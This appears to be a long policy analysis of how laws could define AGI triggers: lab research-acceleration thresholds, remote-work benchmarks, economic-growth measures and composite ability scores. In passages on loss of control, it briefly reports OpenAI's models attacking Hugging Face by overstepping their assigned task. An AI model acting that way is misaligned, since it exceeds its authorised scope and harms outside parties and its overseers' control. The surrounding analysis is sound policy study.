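Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November, that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Four days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic says it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude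 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

These statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings allows more lead time, since test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

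METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This worry is fair and will apply to nearly any good evidence about AI research, so the public is unlikely to see the best evidence on this threshold.

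In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. In an October roadmap, it had promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework sets limits, they will come about two months after the threshold was met.

### Placeholders and promises

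Critics say Anthropic rewrites its levels as its models approach them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he expects any leading developer to change a threshold if one of its models technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

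The timing gives critics some support. In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk from weapons, because that risk comes mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model. This argument is plausible, but a change so close to the release is also what we would expect if Anthropic had run out of time to meet the original standard.

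GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other developers will weaken their commitments too, and notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also gives the counterargument that an honest policy is better than promises a company won't keep.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the early levels were openly placeholders. In 2023 Anthropic warned that its guesses about the higher levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". If it had kept the self-copying threshold for consistency, it would have spent money and staff time on safeguards that it no longer thought the danger required.

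This is a good defence of the new definitions, but it does not justify the change to the promise to pause. Anthropic printed that promise in bold in 2023 and foresaw loosening it only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Its main reason for changing course in 2026 was that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so it had mostly changed its mind about what it was willing to promise, rather than learned something new about dangerous capabilities.

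On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused only the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. The original policy had much the same aim, but the 2023 promise to pause also covered training and stated what had to be in place before the company could resume.

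## The drop-in remote worker: testing whether AI can do a whole job

Anthropic's 2024 threshold for automated research described an AI that could replace a junior researcher who works remotely. The drop-in remote worker is the general version of this milestone, an AI system that can take over any remote employee's job without the surrounding work being redesigned. Part of its appeal is that a manager can tell whether a new hire is doing the job well without having to define intelligence.

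### From the employment test to the drop-in worker

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes his test in its survey of proposals for recognising AGI, none of which is generally accepted. A fraction suits a trigger quite well because lawmakers can choose the threshold. But Nilsson's jobs included physical ones, so a machine would need a capable body to do them all.

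Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, narrowed the idea to remote work and popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an agent that joins a company, goes through the usual induction, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected something like this by 2027. He also thought it would spread faster than earlier AI because companies would not have to rebuild their procedures to use it, as they do with chatbots. The economic effects might therefore be sudden.

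Forecasters were already using a similar milestone. In a written debate in November 2023, three of them estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates differed widely even though they shared a definition: four years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thirteen for Ajeya Cotra and forty for Ege Erdil.

### What a job requires beyond its tasks

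An AI system can do well on individual tasks and still do a whole job badly. A drop-in worker has to keep going for weeks, notice when something agreed on Monday no longer holds on Thursday, and recover from its own mistakes. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) criticises most long tests of AI agents for ending each run as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so testers never see how it copes with hundreds of connected sub-tasks or an unexpected failure.

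A drop-in remote worker also has to learn on the job. A bookkeeper who gets a client's odd expense codes wrong in January should get them right in February. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a test made of independent tasks can't show this improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tries to fix this with connected professional assignments, where experience from one can help with the next.

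Managers often give unclear instructions, such as "Sort out the Henderson account", and a good employee knows when to guess and when to ask. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question when the answer might change the result, and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

A drop-in worker must also use ordinary software. Companies have mostly connected AI to their systems through purpose-built links. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued at Astra's launch that building these links had been a bottleneck. An agent that can use a screen, keyboard and mouse needs no special links, because the software already has an interface for people.

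### The nearest tests

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the market for remote work. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the professional had. Human graders compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The agent's "automation rate" is the share of projects on which its work is accepted. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

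The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model. Some of the early rise came from better test conditions, since by July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But the models had also improved a lot. Under the same July conditions, GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3%.

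OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests more office-bound work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, using tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of them public. Professionals from the same field compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, according to Gizmodo. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 later reached 70.9%, as reported in DQIndia's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

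OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld, and that most workflows now involve at least two applications or services. Developers needed a harder version because above-human scores had been reported for several models on a checked version of the original, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without the internet, taking about 40 minutes per task. On a later version, OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%.

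*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on routine business procedures, such as updating a customer's record and then notifying the right colleague. The tasks are based on workflows from Zapier, a company that connects business software. The agent must find the right connections between programs, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. A program checks whether the correct data ended up in the right places. *AssetForge* (2026) describes a public set of 600 tasks, split equally among finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, with at most 50 model responses per task. In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 53.9%.

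*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage, with 1,490 task instances across 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped turn projects they had already completed into tasks, such as reproducing a computer game and moving a running cheetah from one video into another. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, but none or almost none of the 38 hardest. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, apparently on a different basis. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, which would put it at about 64.5%.

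### Why the scores differ so much

Two models' scores on four of these tests show the spread:

| Test | What earns credit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a client would accept, as good as a professional's | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| AutomationBench | Every required change to the data | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Checks on the finished product | 59.3% | About 59% |
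| OSWorld 2.1, offline part | Correct steps, including partial credit | 79.5% | 89.3% |

The top row suggests that a client would reject most of Fable 5.2's work, although someone who saw only the bottom row might think it was nearly ready to replace office staff.

Part of the gap comes from scoring. Suppose a workflow has eight checks and an agent passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit it scores 90%. If it has to pass all eight, it scores 0.9⁸, or 43%. The agent is equally good in both cases, but an employer who needs a correct payroll will care about the second number.

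Even two scores from the same exam may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 fully completed 22.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, while OpenAI's table lists its score as 48.7%. Partial credit doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since the average scores in the original paper come to only about 40% across its three difficulty tiers. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.4% of tasks in one company's coding agent and 13.2% in another's.

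The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with a professional, but in autumn 2025 their top scores were 47.6% and 2.5%. GDPval relies heavily on written office work, which models are good at. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D design, video and audio. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator and a badly malformed 3D model.

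The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. In minutes, agents could finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game. A trigger based on the length of tasks AI can complete would therefore be a poor guide to whether AI can do remote work in general, although it may work for software.

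All these tests also leave out much of what a job involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required human interaction and checked that each brief was complete, so their index doesn't test how an agent handles an unclear request. Brand and Burnham reviewed the index and GDPval for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expected higher scores on both to come with greater real-world usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

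### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers. The job consists of ten tasks, each taking four hours of a forty-hour week. An AI system does nine of them as well as a good handler. It can't do the tenth, which is to phone claimants whose stories don't add up and decide whether to believe them.

If the calls are easy to separate from everything else, the insurer can give them all to a small team. The calls take 400 hours a week, which is ten full-time jobs, so the system replaces 90 people.

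But a handler may only know what to ask because she has worked through the file herself. If she still has to do that for every claim, automating the other nine tasks saves her no time, and the insurer keeps all 100 people. She might instead be able to rely on the AI's work after checking it. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, the insurer needs 1,800 hours for checking and 400 for calls, so it keeps 55 people and replaces 45. It might also use its lower costs to win ten times as many customers, in which case the calls alone would occupy 100 handlers.

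The system does nine tasks out of ten in every version of this story, so it would always score 90% on a test that weighted all tasks equally. That score is no help in predicting whether the insurer will dismiss no one or nearly everyone.

The system also isn't a drop-in remote worker in any version. In the first version, it replaced 90 people only because the insurer reorganised the job around it. A milestone that requires "no redesign" could therefore come after most of the job losses it was meant to precede. If developers then taught the system to handle the calls, its score would rise by only ten points, but it could replace all 100 handlers at any insurer, even one that had never reorganised the job.

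### Writing the milestone down

A usable version of this trigger might impose a duty when an independent evaluator finds that one AI system can hold at least half of a published list of 50 remote jobs for three months each. The system would have to complete 90% of its assignments to a standard that its manager accepts, without costing more or needing more supervision than an employee. Changing any part of this definition would change when the duty begins.

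A list of programmers and data analysts would trigger the duty much earlier than one that included teachers and video editors. On Agents' Last Exam, two leading models averaged roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and below 25% in education. Requiring AI to do half the jobs on the list is a compromise. One job would be too few to show general ability, and the forecasters' 99% threshold would delay the duty until AI could do almost every remote job.

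Suppose a legislature had adopted the Remote Labor Index as its measure in October 2025 and had to choose what success rate would trigger the duty. A 10% threshold would have triggered it by July 2026, with Fable 5. A 40% threshold would have triggered it on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Making the threshold four times higher would have delayed the duty by only about four months. The choice may matter much more near the top of the scale, since the last few per cent are likely to contain the tasks that are hardest for AI.

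**Cost limit.** The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, less than the median freelancer's price of $200. With a limit of a tenth of the human price, or $20, Fable 5 might have run out of money before it finished. But prices are falling fast. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra launched, GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. It makes sense for a safety rule to set a high limit, because a developer in a race will pay far more for an artificial researcher than it would pay a human one. Anthropic's current research threshold allows five times the human cost.

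**How much supervision.** Some systems could arguably qualify for some jobs already if a person may check every piece of work. With no checking, a system has to notice its own bad work, which Fable 5.2 failed to do when it built a joyless literature course for Mollick. "No more supervision than an employee gets" falls in between, but a new employee gets a lot of supervision in the first month, and an evaluator would have to decide whether AI should get the same.

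Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and calibrated it on older models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%. With a 15% threshold, the AI judge would have wrongly triggered the duty for both models. Fable 5 was the first model that human graders scored above 15%. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could help evaluators decide which systems need the full human test.

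Three months is a reasonable probation period for a person but an awkward one for AI. A trial of GPT-6 Astra that began at its launch on 3 September would have ended on 3 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released its successor, so the result would have arrived when companies were already adopting the newer model. A shorter trial would give more lead time but less evidence of learning on the job. Relying on the full trial alone would therefore be impractical, and a regulator could use a lower score on a quick test to start some precautions while the trial ran.

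### What could arrive first

The milestone would probably give some warning of the dangers of widespread dependence on AI. People could gradually lose control of companies and government offices if AI did most of the work there and too few employees still understood it. That would require AI that can do ordinary jobs with little supervision, and organisations would need time to adopt it. The warning might be short, however. If Aschenbrenner is right that companies could use a drop-in worker without slowly reorganising first, they would come to depend on AI sooner.

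Mass unemployment is a less certain case, as the insurer's dismissal of 90 handlers shows. Companies can redesign jobs around a system that still fails at part of the work, and can do so in many occupations at once. A duty to prepare for job losses should therefore begin well before anyone has built a complete replacement. Employment statistics could help, though they record losses that have already happened.

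Automated AI research could easily come before a general remote worker. AI developers are unusually well placed to reorganise their own work around their models' weaknesses, and they don't need a model that can also do unrelated jobs such as designing a bathroom. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its research threshold, based partly on a forecast, Fable 5.2 still fell short on 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a trigger that required a drop-in worker would have given no warning.

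Loss of control can also begin with a system that cannot do a whole job. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in a summer when the best published automation rate was about 16%. The attack took skill at hacking and a tendency to overstep the assigned task, neither of which requires the ability to keep a job for three months. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity even though clients would have rejected about four-fifths of its freelance work.

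Comparing a model with one employee may also miss some dangers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand copies or helpers on one engineering problem. No remote worker can do that, and an evaluator who tested the model in one job at a time would learn very little about what such a group could do.

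## Defining AGI by its economic effects, and the delay this brings

Tests of paid work estimate what an AI system could do for an employer. Other definitions of AGI are based on what AI has already done to the economy, such as how fast output is growing or how much of the world's work machines do. These definitions were mostly meant for forecasting AI or setting priorities for grants, not for writing laws. They might still appeal to lawmakers, because governments already publish economic statistics and no developer can train a model to score well on them. But by the time an effect shows up in the statistics, the capability behind it may be years old.

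### What each definition would measure

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, his colleague Muehlhauser found that most people who read the definition imagined something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being through history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

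*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious when an advance in AI would count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". Historians could judge from records of income and health, but only with decades of data. Muehlhauser also thought that AI might more or less lock in such a change before its effects arrived, so a duty triggered by those effects could come too late to alter them.

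Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition with three alternatives, one of which is much easier to measure. AI would be transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over 50% of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Fixing the year is sensible because it stops the target from moving. If AI took over all bookkeeping and the bookkeepers became gardeners, bookkeeping would vanish from current wage data. But this version is a capability test with economic weights, because it depends on what AI can do. Evaluators would need wage data from 2016 and a test for every task. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than people, so that they could automate all labour "if implemented".

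Definitions based on economic growth depend on a published number. In a draft report that Open Philanthropy quotes, Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) used 30%. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20–30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

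*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids counting mere recoveries from a slump by requiring output to be more than 30% above its highest level in any previous year. If a war cut output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, that 36% growth would not count. Cotra's wording requires AI to "drive" the growth, which is harder to verify because output figures don't identify causes.

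Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test for a single AI system in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The AI would get $100,000 and have a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, while people approved some steps and signed the documents. The $100 billion test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft applied a similar idea to a whole company.

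The business's accounts would show whether an AI had passed Suleyman's test, but he doesn't specify whether the $1 million is revenue or profit. If it is revenue, an AI could pass by selling goods at a loss. A mediocre AI could also pass by luck, since a few of a thousand such agents might happen on a fad. Suleyman wanted a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system. But an AI can pass only by trading with real customers, so the test could not trigger that pause in time.

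| Definition | What would settle it | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | Long records of income, health and similar measures | Decades after the change begins |
| Ability to do tasks worth over half of 2016 wages (Karnofsky) | 2016 wage data and a test of each task | Before release, if somebody runs the tests |
| World output growing 20–30% a year (Cotra) | World output figures, plus evidence that AI caused the growth | After wide adoption |
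| World output more than 30% above its previous peak (*Explosive growth from AI automation*) | World output figures | After wide adoption |
| $1 million from $100,000 (Suleyman) | One business's accounts | A few months after a trial begins |

### From a capability to a published statistic

A capability first exists inside a laboratory, sometimes for months before release. Companies then have to adopt the system and reorganise their work around it before their output rises much. Statisticians then have to measure the extra output, and publish and revise their figures.

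Adoption has been quick so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, carried out between late February and early April. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. In Canada, 35.9% of workers used it at work in the year to March 2026, according to HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*

But only 31% of the French firms that used generative AI had seen any productivity gains, or about a fifth of all the firms. They expected larger gains over the next three years, and Genre and Parpais concluded that firms' main challenge was now to turn AI into lasting improvements in how they work.

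The usual comparison is with electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how long American factories took to benefit from it. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Owners had little reason to scrap a working steam-powered plant before it wore out. Many who did switch put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up along a shaft, so architects could design single-storey factories around the flow of work.

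*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a modern version of this idea, the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend heavily on reorganisation, much of which is not counted in the statistics, and the measured gains come later. AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can subscribe to it without building new premises. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would shorten the delay further.

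Publication adds a shorter delay. The French survey closed on 3 April, and its results appeared in the bank's September–October bulletin. The American government first estimates a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, then revises the figure for years. A figure for the whole world takes longer because it depends on the slowest countries. Lawmakers would also have to decide which estimate counts. If the first estimate of growth were 20.3% and the revised one 19.6%, a duty triggered by 20% growth would begin and then lapse.

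### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that will raise world output to three times what it would otherwise be, once the whole economy uses it. The laboratory releases the AI after six months, and about 1% of the economy adopts it at once. After that, the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 7% of the economy after three years, 39% after six and 91% after ten. Each user needs two years to reorganise before gaining anything from the AI. Without the AI, output would grow by 3% a year. Statisticians publish each year's figure six months after the year ends.

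If t is the number of years since release, the ratio of users to non-users is r(t) = 0.01 × 2ᵗ, and the share of the economy using the AI is a(t) = r(t)/(1 + r(t)). Output is proportional to 1.03ᵗ × (1 + 2a(t − 2)).

Growth is 9.8% in the fifth year after release, 14.5% in the sixth and 19.9% in the seventh. It peaks at 23.5% in the eighth and then declines. A trigger set at 20% therefore fires on the eighth-year figure. Release takes six months and publication of the figure another six, so the trigger fires nine years after the laboratory built the system, when 78% of the economy is already using it. A trigger set at 30% never fires, although the AI eventually triples world output.

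The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Trigger at 10% growth | Trigger at 20% | Trigger at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 years | 9 years | Never |
| AI doubles output instead of tripling it | 8 years | Never | Never |
| AI triples output, and the ratio of users to non-users quadruples each year | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| The same, with no time needed to reorganise | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years |

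The bottom row is close to Aschenbrenner's picture of drop-in workers, and it still shows a gap of three years or more. The example leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which could make growth much faster, and bottlenecks such as a shortage of power stations, which could make growth slower.

A lower threshold would be reached somewhat sooner but would cause false alarms. World output grew by about 6% in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, so a 5% trigger would have fired even though AI didn't cause the growth. Comparing output with its previous peak would have prevented that false alarm, but a low threshold could still fire in an ordinary boom.

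Experts also disagree widely about how much growth advanced AI would bring. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Aschenbrenner's figure of 30% or more.

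RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a world in which AI can completely replace human workers and one in which it only assists them. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement. If that is about right, AI could become able to do everyone's job while growth stays far below 20%.

### What the statistics of 2026 would have triggered

Neither a trigger set at 20% growth nor one based on total employment would have fired by December 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied American payroll records through June 2026 and found no evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy. Employment in its sample had risen by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs whose tasks AI can most easily do or help with.

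Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

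French data show a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). In *Generative AI*, an October Banque de France post on the study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues added that contract terminations were also falling. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

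In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study with data to August. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in those jobs, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, cited American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as other possible explanations for the decline.

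Suppose all three countries had promised to subsidise first jobs once young workers in exposed occupations fell 15 percentage points behind their peers. The subsidies would have started in the United States and France but not in Canada. That might reflect real differences between the countries, but the studies also used different measures: the number of people employed, permanent hires, and the hiring rate. Another measure might have changed the result for Canada. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, although it was studying a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, well before ChatGPT.

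A single research team can also get different results from the same data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally reported a headline decline of 13% for July 2025, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Their newer, simpler measure gives 15%. A 14% trigger would have been met under the newer measure but not the original one, so a law would have to specify the calculation as well as the threshold.

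The cause is uncertain too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the American gap persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrank when they controlled for education, and it was larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

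### Where a late trigger is good enough

Waiting for economic effects makes sense for policies about jobs and incomes. Payroll data would show whether 90 of the insurer's claims handlers had lost their jobs or none had, which no test of its AI could predict. American law already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate is high enough, and a similar rule could cover young people in occupations exposed to AI. The windfall clause depends on profits for much the same reason.

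Uncertainty about the cause also matters less here, because a graduate who can't find work needs help whether AI or a tariff is responsible. That uncertainty would matter more for a tax on AI developers, who could reasonably object to paying for the effects of a tariff.

Economic effects are harder to fake than test scores. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, but it can't alter millions of payroll records. It can, however, delay the trigger by keeping its best system to itself. A model used only for research inside the laboratory might add almost nothing to national output while becoming very dangerous.

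An economic trigger is therefore a poor way to prevent sudden harm. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as expecting growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. In that scenario a growth trigger would never fire. The problem also applies to less extreme harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, while the payroll data, which ran through June, showed no economy-wide displacement.

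### Earlier indicators

Governments could shorten the delay by tying the trigger to adoption instead of growth. In the worked example, a trigger set at adoption by 10% of the economy would fire about four and a half years after the laboratory built the system, half as long as the wait for 20% growth. But the trigger would need a careful definition of "use". Two-thirds of French firms already count as using AI, far above a 10% threshold, and some of them may only be trying out a chatbot.

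AI companies can count their revenue within weeks, so this measure is available sooner. It is a rough guide to how much customers value the systems, but quickly falling prices can hide growth in use. If the price of a task fell by two-thirds while customers doubled their use, revenue would fall by a third. Revenue also excludes the use of models that people download and run for free.

The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes could give a warning before release, which national statistics can't do. It is also closely related to the automation of AI research, where lead time matters most. But a line of code may be trivial or may contain the central idea of a new training method, and the share can approach 100% while people still make all the difficult decisions. A rise from 90% to 95% would therefore be weak evidence that research had sped up. The developer also keeps the records, and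 it could change how it attributes code if a burdensome duty depended on the figure. A high share would be a good reason to send in outside reviewers to find out what the AI was contributing.

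## Scoring progress towards AGI as a percentage or an index

National statistics show the effects of a capability years late, but a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. If testers could sum up a model's general ability in one number, a law could set the value at which a duty begins. The two scores that come closest are a percentage on which 100% means AGI and an index run by Epoch AI, which has no maximum and no value that marks AGI. Both are composite scores, which combine results from many tests, and either could replace a list of thresholds if dangerous abilities rose along with general ability.

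### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics.

They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide which abilities that covers. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many tests and seeing which results rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Nearly all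 major intelligence tests now follow it. One standard list has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

Their ten remaining abilities are worth ten percentage points each:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
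|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
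| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of smaller items. For example, long-term memory retrieval has up to six points for producing ideas fluently and up to four for not making things up. Both models got four points for fluency. They got none for accuracy because they often stated falsehoods as facts.

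*A Definition of AGI* describes the tasks and gives examples, but it sets no fixed exam and leaves graders to use the best tests available at the time. It also advises them to reword questions, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. This approach should keep the definition useful for longer than a public benchmark, but it means that two graders can give the same model different scores. The paper allows for this and leaves readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable, though a court would want a firmer standard.

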